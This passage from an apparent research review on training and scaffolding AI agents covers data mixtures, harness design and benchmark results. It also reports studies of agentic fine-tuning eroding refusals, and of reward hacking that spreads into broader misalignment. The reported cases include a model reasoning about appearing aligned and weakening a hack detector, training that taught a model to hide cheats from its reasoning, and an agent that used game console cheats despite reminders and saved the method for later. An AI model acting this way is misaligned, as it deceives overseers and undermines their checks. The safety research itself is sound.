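| 70B | Trajectories only | 2.47 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 70B | Mixture | 2.55 | 1.40 | 0.96 |

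Training on trajectories alone badly damaged the two smaller models. The 7B model lost about two-thirds of its general score and three-quarters of its score on unseen agent tasks. Its scores held up only in the six settings it was trained on, and even there it did worse than the model trained on the mixture. The 70B model lost much less of its general score, and its score on unseen agent tasks improved.

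The chat data also accounted for practically all of the improvement on unseen agent tasks at 7B and 13B, although it contained no agent trajectories. The trajectories clearly added to that improvement only at 70B, where the mixture scored 1.40 against 0.98 for chat data alone. Zeng and colleagues suggest that agent skills may generalise only in models above a certain size. That is possible, but the evidence is a single model. The team also chose η using the 7B model's results on the same unseen tasks, which may slightly inflate the mixture's scores.

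The mixture also lowered the 70B model's knowledge and coding scores by two to three points, but its average general score barely changed because gains in school maths and conversation made up for these losses.

### How much of the gain was formatting?

Fine-tuning made elementary mistakes rarer. For example, before fine-tuning, the 70B model repeated the same action in a household task until it failed. In a database lookup task, it responded to an error by asking the user to write the missing function. The fine-tuned model changed its approach in the first task and corrected its function call in the second.

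The scores on unseen tasks also suggest that some of the improvement came from better formatting. On MiniWoB++, a set of small computer tasks, the untrained 70B model succeeded 0.7% of the time and the untrained 13B model 19.6%. The larger model is unlikely to have known less about using a computer, so it probably failed to write its actions in the required form. Fine-tuning on the mixture raised the 70B model's score to 60.7%, which accounted for over a third of its total gain on unseen tasks. On WebArena, where the tasks take more planning, its score rose only from 0.6% to 3.8%.

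In *Enhancing the General Agent Capabilities of Low-Parameter LLMs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of loss on 7B and 13B models. They found that a model that lost general ability also lost agent ability, so they gave their agent data a small weight too. They also reported far fewer formatting errors and invented outputs after fine-tuning. These improvements matter because an agent that can't write a valid tool call is useless, but a newer model that already writes valid calls has less to gain from this kind of agent data.

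### Do current models still need the mixture?

Apparently, a capable model can now train on trajectories alone without losing its general skills. After fine-tuning on 2,852 long trajectories, Zou and colleagues' model improved on all 12 of their benchmarks, including those for general reasoning. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of safety in tool-using models, fine-tuned models on four sets of tool-use data and found no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

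Other recent experiments did find damage, though not always to general skills. Su and colleagues saw a loss in long-text reading. GLM-4.6 became a worse agent after training on 66,000 SWE-smith samples, but improved slightly when trained instead on 239 better-matched trajectories. Training on the larger set also involved far more weight updates, so the amount of training may matter as much as the content of the data.

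MMLU measures whether a model has kept its factual knowledge. A model could pass it and still give worse explanations, or call a tool when the user only wanted an answer. Zeng and colleagues included a conversation test partly for this reason. To find out whether mixing still helps, a developer would have to repeat their comparison of chat data alone, trajectories alone and the two mixed on a current model, and include a conversation test.

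Developers who want one model for many uses still seem to mix general data with agent data. Kimi K3's RL covered general tasks as well as coding and agent work, and Peng and colleagues used three tokens of general text in mid-training for every token made from trajectories. That is close to the share that Zeng and colleagues chose, but when trajectories are long, agent data's share of examples can be very different from its share of tokens. The invented Django repair had 6,000 trained tokens, and the matching chat example had 240. With four chat examples for every repair, agent data would be a fifth of the examples but 86% of the trained tokens. Making it a fifth of the trained tokens would take 100 chat examples per repair, which would nearly double the amount of text to process.

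The version that needs less processing adds only about 3%, so it is worth trying even if the benefit is uncertain. It may protect less than the original recipe did, because the 2023 trajectories were short enough that the two ways of counting gave more similar results.

### Harmless trajectories and harmful requests

A model can keep its general skills and still lose some of its safety training. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, using agent data that contained no harmful tasks. They fine-tuned three open-weight chat models on web browsing and, separately, on solving tasks by writing code. They also fine-tuned two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the coding data.

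They then gave the models harmful tasks, such as sharing files illegally. They tested browsing on WebDojo, a benchmark they built, with 63 harmful tasks in the final test, and code on an existing benchmark, RedCode-Exec. Each entry below gives the rate before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Harmful web tasks completed (%) | Harmful web tasks refused (%) | Harmful code tasks completed (%) | Harmful code tasks refused (%) |
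|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | not tested | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | not tested | not tested | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning. Hahm and colleagues describe this as a loss of alignment, but some of it is greater competence. An agent has to be able to use a website before it can do harm with it, and before fine-tuning, the three open models completed only 2% to 5% of ordinary web tasks. Qwen2.5-7B went from completing 9 of the 63 harmful web tasks to 36, but its refusals also rose from 2 to 8, so lost refusals can't explain the increase. They may explain part of the change in Llama-3.1-8B, which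 completed 24 more harmful tasks and refused 15 fewer. On code tasks, refusals fell in all five models, though only slightly in GPT-4o-mini.

The web figures are also imprecise. In the table, the fine-tuned Llama agent completed 62% of the harmful web tasks and refused 8%, but in another experiment in the same paper it completed 76% and refused none.

The low refusal rates before fine-tuning matter as much as the changes. These were chat models with safety training, yet two of the three refused only 2 of the 63 harmful web tasks. Their safety training had barely carried over to the agent format, and this was harder to notice because they were bad at carrying out the tasks. Restoring the original refusal rates would therefore not be enough, since a more capable agent has to refuse more often than the chat model did.

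### Why refusals disappear

Before fine-tuning, every refusal by the Llama model on WebDojo began with "I cannot". The first few tokens largely determine whether a response is a refusal, because the model seldom switches between refusing and doing the task partway through. Ordinary agent data contains only tasks the agent should carry out, so every response in it opens with reasoning or an action that moves the task forward. SFT makes those openings more likely, and Hahm and colleagues found that they became much more likely on harmful tasks too.

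The fine-tuned agents still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. Hahm and colleagues trained a linear probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on harmful and harmless instructions. In the fine-tuned agents, the probe still responded strongly to words such as "hacking tools" in a request, but the signal had faded by the last token before the response. When the team added the probe's direction back at that token, the Llama agent's refusal rate on WebDojo rose from 0% to 95.9%. Agent training seems to have weakened the connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. This is more encouraging than a loss of recognition, because examples of refusal may be enough to restore the connection.

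Hahm and colleagues addressed the problem by adding a short sentence to the start of the agent's response while it was running, instead of trying such examples. Starting with "I can't" made the Llama agent refuse every harmful web task, but cut its success on ordinary web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%. To find a better opening, they had a language model propose 100 candidates over 20 rounds. They scored each candidate by the share of harmless tasks completed plus the share of harmful tasks refused.

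The best openings raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on code, while lowering success on harmless tasks by about 2 points. Code remained harder to protect. The Llama agent refused 35.6% of the harmful code tasks with the new opening, and 39.1% when a separate model also screened requests. These results show that an agent can refuse many harmful tasks and still be useful. But the opening is part of the scaffolding rather than the training data, so the protection disappears if someone runs the same weights in another harness.

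### Removing the harmful actions is not enough

Some trajectory collections contain harmful behaviour, and deleting it before training does not always prevent misalignment. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* tested this with synthetic data. For one dataset, the researchers prompted the generating model to include harmful actions, and for another they filtered those actions out. A model fine-tuned on the filtered data still became misaligned when it acted as an agent.

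Their explanation is that the prompt affects everything the generating model writes, not just the actions a filter can recognise. The traces might be in the tool names and arguments or in the order of the calls, but the experiments don't determine which. Even without a harmful prompt, the amount of misalignment depended on which model had generated the data. The choice of teacher therefore affects safety as well as what the student can learn, and a developer who downloads trajectories needs to know which model produced them and with what instructions.

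The same study shows that chat-style safety tests can mislead. All four fine-tuned models, including one trained on ToolACE, an ordinary set of tool-use examples, did worse on tests of hazardous knowledge, gender bias, toxic language and common falsehoods. The losses were about the same size in each model, but the models behaved clearly differently as agents. A developer who ran only the chat tests could not have identified the dangerous one.

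### Learning to cheat in RL

SFT trains the model to imitate the trajectories it is given, but RL can teach behaviour that no one demonstrated. If a test can be passed without doing the task, the model can learn to do that because the verifier still rewards it. This is called reward hacking. Long tasks make it worse because the model rarely succeeds legitimately, and GRPO reinforces a cheating attempt most strongly when it is the only one in its group to pass.

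In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an experiment on what else a model learns from reward hacking. They gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with RL in coding environments from Anthropic's own training runs, which they knew were open to those cheats. The model learned to make the tests report success without solving the problems.

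The training rewarded nothing worse than that, but the effects spread well beyond coding tests. The model cooperated with users who had malicious aims and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned. They also had it use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, to work on the software for the same research project. One task was to build a detector for reward hacking, and the model deliberately weakened the detector in 12% of attempts.

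The team then trained the model on ordinary chat prompts with RL from human feedback, a standard form of safety training in which a separate model trained on people's preferences scores the responses. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned in agent tasks. This is the clearest evidence that chat safety data can fail to transfer to agent tasks, because the researchers knew the model was misaligned beforehand and could observe where the training fixed it. The result also suggests that chat safety training can make misalignment harder for a developer to detect, since it removes the signs from the tests that are easiest to run.

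Three measures did work:

- The researchers could prevent the cheating itself, for instance by penalising it when they detected it.
- They could widen the safety training beyond chat, so that its prompts covered a greater variety of situations.
- They could tell the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in that environment, which they call inoculation prompting.

Inoculation prompting did not stop the cheating, which still occurred more than 99% of the time, but it reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to associate success with breaking rules in general when it cheats against instructions, but learns only a trick for one kind of test when it has permission. A developer who uses the method still needs to fix the environments, because the resulting model is bad at programming.

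The experiment made cheating more likely than in a normal training run by telling the model about the cheats and selecting environments where they worked. RL may play a smaller role in Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was surprised to find that most of these models' safety-relevant properties seem to come from pre-training and SFT together, but cautions that this may not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini. The two results are compatible, since RL that mostly rewards honest work could leave a model's character largely as SFT formed it, while RL that rewards cheating changes it.

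Developers can't easily tell which situation they are in. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that its audits before release did not detect misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise misconfigured so that no permitted solution exists. It is also repairing or removing training environments that reward misbehaviour. It says reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models improve.

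Failures in agent work also occur outside experiments that try to produce them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and mislabelling data in test scenarios where they acted on their own. These are finished models, so any stage of their training could be the cause.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

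Penalising cheating can backfire if the penalty depends on what the model writes about it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which pressure against shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning. Google reports, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

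If the features of the solutions fairly measure how often the model cheated, there were 126 hacks at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the words in the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had more than halved, when it had probably increased.

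The training rewarded the model for leaving cheats out of its reasoning. Suppose an honest failure earns 0, a successful cheat earns 1, and a cheat that the grader notices in the reasoning also earns 0. The model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or, more easily, by not mentioning the cheat. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheats about as often as before, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change.

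The result comes from one small run, and other models may respond differently. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could make them more likely to cheat under this kind of pressure without mentioning it there.

SFT data could have a similar problem. If a developer removes every trajectory whose reasoning mentions a shortcut, the trajectories where the teacher took a shortcut without mentioning it will remain, and the student will learn from them. Filters should therefore check the actions and the finished work. They can also use the reasoning to find cases worth checking, as long as the remaining trajectories aren't mainly those with uninformative reasoning.

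### What agent safety data must contain

Chat safety data mostly consists of a harmful request followed by a refusal. An agent often can't tell from the request alone whether a task is harmful. Suppose someone asks an agent to change Django's login function so that a "support account" always works. The agent would spend its first turns finding and reading the code, as it would for a legitimate fix, and might discover only in turn 12 that the change would let a stranger into every customer's site. Safety data for agents needs to include trajectories in which the agent begins with useful work, stops when it discovers the harm, and explains why instead of making the next edit. The data should also show what to do about changes the agent has already made, a problem that never arises in chat.

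These trajectories need harmless counterparts that look almost the same, such as one in which the agent adds a temporary account to a test copy of the site with no real users. Without them, the model could learn to stop whenever it sees login code. The fixed "I can't" opening had a similar effect, halving the Llama agent's success on ordinary web tasks.

Agents also need examples of tasks they can't complete honestly. Some repair tasks have hidden tests that reject every reasonable solution, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, and training environments built the same way probably contain similar faults. If the agent is rewarded only for passing the tests, an accurate report that the task is impossible earns the same as giving up, and cheating earns more than either. A developer can include tasks with no permitted solution and reward the agent for reporting what it tried and why it stopped.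 A test suite can't judge such a report, so the developer needs a rubric or some other verifier that compares the report with the record of the run.

The data also has to use the formats the agent will work in, with the same tool calls, long observations and system instructions. After agent training, Hahm and colleagues' models could still recognise harm but no longer acted on it when working as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model behaved well in chat while remaining misaligned as an agent. Both results suggest that safety behaviour depends on context, much as formatting skills do. A developer training for several harnesses would be wise to include safety examples for each.

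It is unclear how many such trajectories a model needs. Zeng and colleagues chose their share of agent data by trying a range of values, and a developer could choose the amount of safety data the same way, by measuring both refusals and success on ordinary tasks. The tests would need more tasks than WebDojo's 63, each of which changes the score by 1.6 percentage points, and would need to include long runs in which the reason to stop appears late.

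## Does agent training beat better scaffolding around the same model?

Hahm and colleagues restored an agent's refusals by changing the scaffolding instead of the weights. A developer who wants a more capable agent has the same choice, but published comparisons often change both at once. Write S(w, h) for the score of a model with weights w in harness h. If w₀ is the original model, w₁ the trained one, h₀ a plain harness and h₁ a better one, then

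effect of training = S(w₁, h₀) − S(w₀, h₀)

effect of scaffolding = S(w₀, h₁) − S(w₀, h₀)

Most studies measure only one of these. Very few also measure S(w₁, h₁), which shows whether the two gains add up.

### Same harness, new weights

Song, Ramaneti and colleagues ran the broadest test of training. After converting 13 agent datasets into one format, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct at three sizes on a mixture of them and compared each model with its original version in the same harness. For GAIA, they used the 7B Qwen2.5-Instruct instead of the Coder version. Each entry gives the score before and after training.

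| Benchmark | Harness | 7B (%) | 14B (%) | 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent | 0.4 → 20.2 | 2.0 → 34.4 | 2.2 → 40.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands | 2.8 → 20.4 | 5.8 → 30.6 | 10.6 → 36.8 |
| WebArena | AgentLab | 4.5 → 21.0 | 5.5 → 22.2 | 10.9 → 22.9 |
| AgentBench, operating-system tasks | OpenHands | 3.5 → 27.1 | 2.8 → 20.8 | 27.8 → 34.7 |
| GAIA | OpenHands | 7.3 → 9.1 | not reported | not reported |

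Training raised scores in all 13 comparisons, by an average of about 20 percentage points. The gain on GAIA was only 1.8 points, perhaps because none of the 13 datasets consists mainly of open-ended research. On WebArena, the trained 32B model scored less than two points higher than the trained 7B model, so something other than size was limiting their scores.

It is less clear that the mixture was better than one well-chosen dataset. In SWE-agent, the 32B model had already reached 40.2% when trained on SWE-smith's trajectories alone, compared with 40.3% for the mixture. At 7B, the mixture did better, scoring 20.2% against 15.2%. Song, Ramaneti and colleagues also ran their own comparisons on smaller models.

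| Benchmark | Model | Single-domain data | Single-domain score (%) | Mixture score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen2.5-7B | SWE-smith | 1.0 | 10.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-8B | SWE-smith | 11.0 | 16.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-8B | CodeActInstruct and Code-Feedback | 0.2 | 16.6 |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5-7B | Go-Browse | 16.0 | 20.1 |
| AgentBench, operating-system tasks | Qwen3-8B | AgentInstruct | 21.5 | 25.7 |
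| GAIA | Qwen2.5-7B | AgentInstruct | 0.6 | 9.1 |

Training on the mixture gave the higher score in every comparison, but this may be partly because the mixture was larger. The coding mixture was about six times the size of the SWE-smith set. Go-Browse also reports 21.7% on WebArena from the same 7B model in a different harness, slightly above the mixture's score. On GAIA, the untrained model scored 7.3%, so most of the mixture's lead there comes from the drop in score caused by training on AgentInstruct alone.

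### What a score near zero means

Agent training raised the model's score in SWE-agent from 2.2% to 40.3%. Without agent training, the same model solved 10.6% of the same tasks in OpenHands, a harness that suited it better. Switching harnesses would therefore have matched about eight of the 38 points gained through training.

The operating-system tasks show a similar effect. The untrained 14B model scored 2.8% and the untrained 32B model 27.8%. Doubling a model's size is unlikely to make it ten times as good at using a command line, so the smaller model was probably failing to follow the format. The 32B model could already handle the format, which left less for training to improve, and it gained only 6.9 points. Part of the improvement in Zeng and colleagues' early agents also came from fewer formatting errors.

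Training added 26.2 points even in OpenHands, where the untrained 32B model did best, so format can't explain the whole gain. Switching harness added 8.4 points for this model, about a third as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair to scaffolding because nobody had tuned either harness to the untrained model.

Newer models also start from higher scores. Fine-tuning by Raoof and colleagues raised Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 29.1% to 54.0%, a gain of 25 points. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an open framework for training agents, started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which already solved 61.4%. A combination of RL and on-policy distillation raised that to 69.3%, a gain of 8 points. The projects used different data and methods, but this pattern would be expected if general models now come with much of the agent training that developers used to add.

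### Same weights, new harness

Several recent projects use a language model to improve an agent's harness without changing the agent's weights. The model reads records of failed attempts, rewrites the prompts or tools, and keeps the changes that raise the score.

*AutoSaddler* (2026) used this approach with Claude Opus 4.6, then gave the finished harness to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It reports that Haiku scored 30.0% on GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants, with the default harness and 35.6% with the new one. Harnesses from two competing methods scored 30.2% and 31.4%, so a redesign does not guarantee an improvement. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.0% with a harness that offered only a command line and 73.8% with one developed with GPT-5.4. The gain was almost as large on tasks not used to develop the harness.

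*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports a less favourable result from testing optimised harnesses on Terminal-Bench tasks set aside from the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The harnesses had helped on the tasks used to optimise them, so the search had apparently found fixes specific to those tasks. Harnesses can overfit just as models can, so researchers need separate test tasks for both.

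In these studies, moving a strong model from a workable harness to a better one added zero to six points, far less than the 65 points that one harness, Prime Agent, appears to add.

### Prime Agent and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. The agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports raising the score from 30% to 95.5% without changing the model.

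Prime Agent gives the model a single tool, a Python session that stays open throughout the task. The model can store long documents and earlier results there and search them with code, so they don't have to fit in its context. It starts a helper agent by calling a function. It can also save notes, instructions and working code for later.

The model was Claude Opus 5, according to Karten, Zhang and Thomas's launch post, also called *Prime Agent*. The 30% is an outside figure that matches the 30.16% in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. Karten and colleagues warn that the comparison does not isolate the effect of their harness. They used the outside figure because their own runs in the developers' harnesses scored below the published results. They also adapted their prompt from another system for these games.

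Other harnesses have done at least as well. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, reports 99.95% with Opus 5 in a minimal general-purpose harness, and Nvidia reports 100% on the public games with a harness it had previously used to optimise low-level code. High scores therefore don't depend on Prime Agent's particular design, and it seems more likely that the official harness was limiting the model's performance.

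In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest part of the history once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

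ARC Prize later ran a similar comparison on private games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a newer model's results in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and in one that preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Harness that keeps reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
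| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

This is much better evidence than the Prime Agent comparison, because one organisation tested one model on one set of games. The better harness raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort, and its runs cost less. With its reasoning preserved, the model hardly needed extra effort, presumably because it no longer had to work out each game again at every turn.

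Part of this improvement still depends on training. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept and their long histories summarised, and the better harness restores those conditions. The result shows how much performance a trained model can lose in a harness that doesn't match its training. This also makes it harder to compare models from different companies, since each may need different settings. The Decoder reports that François Chollet of ARC Prize considers using different settings acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

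Outside these games, Prime Agent's advantage is smaller and depends on which harness it replaces. Karten and colleagues compared it with other harnesses on nine tests involving long documents, long reasoning or long programs. The averages below are rough because the tests use different scoring methods.

| Model | Other harness | Tests where Prime Agent scored higher | Average difference (points) |
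|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Pi | 8 of 9 | +10.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 6 of 9 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 6 of 9 | +1.1 |

The companies that made Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also made Claude Code and Codex, whereas GLM's developer did not make Pi. The small differences for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore consistent with these models already having a harness matched to their training. In another experiment, agents tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, sometimes working for days. Karten and colleagues found that the choice of harness mattered little compared with the noise between runs.

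### Which models can use a better harness?

A harness can supply information or tools, but the model has to make use of them. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They built three versions of the harness:

- The low version describes each tool in one line and returns only the raw observation.
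- The middle version also lists the tool calls that are valid at each step.
- The high version adds detailed descriptions of the tools and tells the agent what it is carrying.

All the untrained models did better with more information, but the strongest, GPT-5 Mini, gained the most. On the hardest chores, which involve moving two objects, its success rate rose from 17.1% with the low version to 61.0% with the high version. Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters solved none of these chores in most versions, since a list of valid calls is little help to a model that can't plan which one to make.

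GLM-5.2 gained more from Prime Agent than Opus 5 did, so the gain from a new harness doesn't depend only on the model's strength. It also depends on how good the old harness was. A weak model may be unable to use an improvement, while a strong model already in a good harness may have little left to gain.

### Adding the harness after training

Kim, Choi and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models with RL in each version of the harness, so they could test combinations of training and scaffolding. The 7B model trained with GRPO in a simple harness and later given the high version scored 22.5 points below the same model trained in the high version from the start.

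A 3B model trained with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps, scored 67.6% when the high version was added only for the test. Further training in that version, using a fifth of the original budget, raised the score to 75.9%, still below the 82.1% reached by a model trained in it throughout. The gains from training and scaffolding therefore depended on each other, so measuring them separately and adding the results would have given the wrong total.

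The harness also made up for a smaller model. With GRPO, a 3B model trained in the high version beat a 7B model trained in the low version by 14.1 points. However, the middle and high versions get an exact list of valid calls at each step from the simulator. Real software seldom provides such a list, so part of this benefit comes from information that a developer could not easily supply elsewhere.

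Training in a poor harness also hurt performance when the tools changed. In training, the agent walked to a drawer by writing `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. One test merged several tools, so the same action became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`, and the instructions explained the new tools. The 7B model trained with GRPO in the low version succeeded 2.7% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the same model without training.

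GiGPO had produced a much better agent in the original setting, but it didn't solve this problem. After training in the low version, 81% of the agent's calls were invalid under the new scheme, often because it made up tool names such as `GoToLocation`. After training in the high version, only about 4% were invalid, and success fell from 86.9% to 69.6%. Richer descriptions seem to have taught the model to read them instead of memorising its tools. A smaller test on a simulated shopping site gave a similar result, but both environments are simple and both models are small.

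### Do trained gains survive in another harness?

Studies of coding agents disagree sharply on how well skills transfer between harnesses. When Ahmad and colleagues switched models between OpenHands and SWE-agent, scores fell by less than five points. Peng, Yao and colleagues found a far larger drop between their two harnesses, from 53.5–57.9% in the one used for training to 19.0–28.0% in the other. How far a skill transfers must depend partly on how similar the harnesses are and how varied the training was.

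*CoTrace* (2026), which improves a model and its harness together, shows that a trained model's score can depend heavily on the harness used to test it. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repair tasks, the model solved 34.7% before training, 24.7% after SFT and 36.7% after RL when run in mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness from outside the project. The SFT model solved 35.0% in the harness developed alongside it, so the mini-swe-agent scores alone would exaggerate the harm done by SFT.

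Most of the difference came from attempts that ended without a repair. In mini-swe-agent, the SFT model submitted nothing on 155 tasks, compared with 64 in its own harness. The model could still repair code in mini-swe-agent, where about half of the repairs it submitted were correct, a slightly higher share than in its own harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the project's original harness, SFT made almost no difference, with an average of 18.3 tasks solved after training and 18.7 before.

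This makes it hard to rank models fairly in one harness. SERA, an open coding model, was trained on trajectories recorded in SWE-agent, while Raoof and colleagues used Terminus 2 for their own model. They therefore ran SERA in both harnesses, plotted the two sets of scores separately and used the better score on each benchmark to calculate its average. If they had tested it only in Terminus 2, they might have mistaken an unfamiliar format for poor training. Their main results table also gives each model its better score. That is fair to models from other projects, but it hides how much performance each model loses in a different harness, which matters to anyone who wants to run the model in another product.

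Training in several harnesses can reduce how much of the gain is lost when a model switches between them. *OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) places a small program between the harness and the model to record every request and reply, so a model can be trained in a harness without rebuilding it. For assistants doing everyday office tasks, training in a harness called ZeroClaw added 13.5 points there but only 3.3 and 4.6 in two harnesses the model hadn't seen. Training in all three added 9.5 and 20.3 points in those two and 16.0 in ZeroClaw, 2.5 more than training in ZeroClaw alone.

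*Harness-S* (2026) trains a model using variants of its main harness that recover from errors in different ways. When the model fails a task in the main harness, it tries again in the variants and learns from the successful attempts. After training, it runs in the main harness without the variants. It kept its lead over ordinary GRPO when tested in Claude Code and in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, but scored lower in both than in the main harness. Simply mixing several harnesses during GRPO transferred less well.

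A new harness can also improve a trained model. Peng, Yao and colleagues trained an assistant that, running in a basic loop, solved 59.6% of the tasks in Claw-Eval at least once in three attempts. In ZeroClaw, a stronger harness, it solved 73.9%. Agent training therefore does not have to make a model dependent on one harness.

### Models that write their own scaffolding

Karten and colleagues found that models left many of Prime Agent's features unused, which they attribute to the models not having been trained with those features. They expect the next large gains to come from training models and harnesses together. Some developers already train models to do work the harness used to do. Kimi K2.5 learned when to create helper agents, and the models in *CompactionRL* learned to write their own summaries.

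*Ornith-1.5* (Ornith, 2026) takes this further with a family of open models trained to write both their tasks and their scaffolding. In each training cycle, the model first proposes a task harder than those it has already solved. It then writes a scaffold for that task, including instructions, tools and a plan for dividing up the work. Finally, it attempts the task several times, and RL uses the results to improve all three steps.

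A proposed task earns the reward

R(task) = V × D × N

where V measures whether the task is valid and checkable, D whether it has the right difficulty, and N how much it differs from earlier tasks. Because the three are multiplied, an invalid task earns nothing however difficult or original it is. If the model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the difficulty term is

D = exp(−(p − 0.2)² / 2σ²)

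where σ sets how quickly the reward falls away from the target. The best tasks are those that the model solves one time in five. As it improves, it solves them more often, their reward drops, and it has to propose harder ones.

The formula treats solve rates above and below the target alike, so a task the model never solves gets the same difficulty score as one it solves 40% of the time. This is a weakness because with GRPO, which Ornith uses, the model can learn only from attempts at the second task. The validity checks may remove some impossible tasks, since they require a trusted solution to pass.

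In Ornith's system, the scaffold also contains the code that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A model that writes this code could make the test too easy, so Ornith separately rewards the scaffold for matching the task, measuring quality accurately and resisting cheating. An agent that can rewrite its scaffold can also store a way to cheat there, even if its weights never change. In one Prime Agent run of the factory-building game Factorio, the agent discovered console commands that put materials straight into its machines. It used them despite reminders not to cheat, then saved the method as a skill for later use.

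Ornith reports that its largest model, with 397 billion parameters, scores 86.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. That score is for the model and its scaffold together, so it doesn't show how much the model gained from better scaffolds and how much from better problem-solving. To separate the two, researchers could test the trained model in a plain harness and the original model with the scaffolds that the trained model wrote.

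*HarnessNet* (2026) partly tests this by comparing Ornith's 9-billion-parameter model with Qwen3.5-9B, the model Ornith trained it from. Both failed most ALFWorld chores without a harness, and both improved to about the same level in a harness that divides the work among four cooperating agents. Ornith's additional training therefore gave its model no clear advantage under these conditions. However, the researchers had developed the harness with Qwen3.5-9B, which may have favoured that model, and Ornith's model had no chance to write its own scaffold.

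## Do specialised agent models beat the strongest general models?

Most of the experiments on training and scaffolding start from one model and measure what changes. A team choosing an agent has to compare models from different companies that run in different harnesses, at prices up to 60 times apart. In 2026, several specialised agent models came close to the best general models in such comparisons. A few beat them, usually on a test that the specialised model's developer had built or chosen.

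### A coding model against its contemporaries

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released SWE-1.7 in July 2026. The company trained it by running more RL on Kimi K2.7 Code, a Moonshot model that had already been through extensive RL. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with general models on three benchmarks, shown in the first three rows below.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.7 Code (%) | SWE-1.7 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) |
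|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1 | 42.3 | 43.0 | 46.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 84.2 | 86.9 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.5 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 84.4 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 31.0 | 37.7 | 67.0 | 59.0 |

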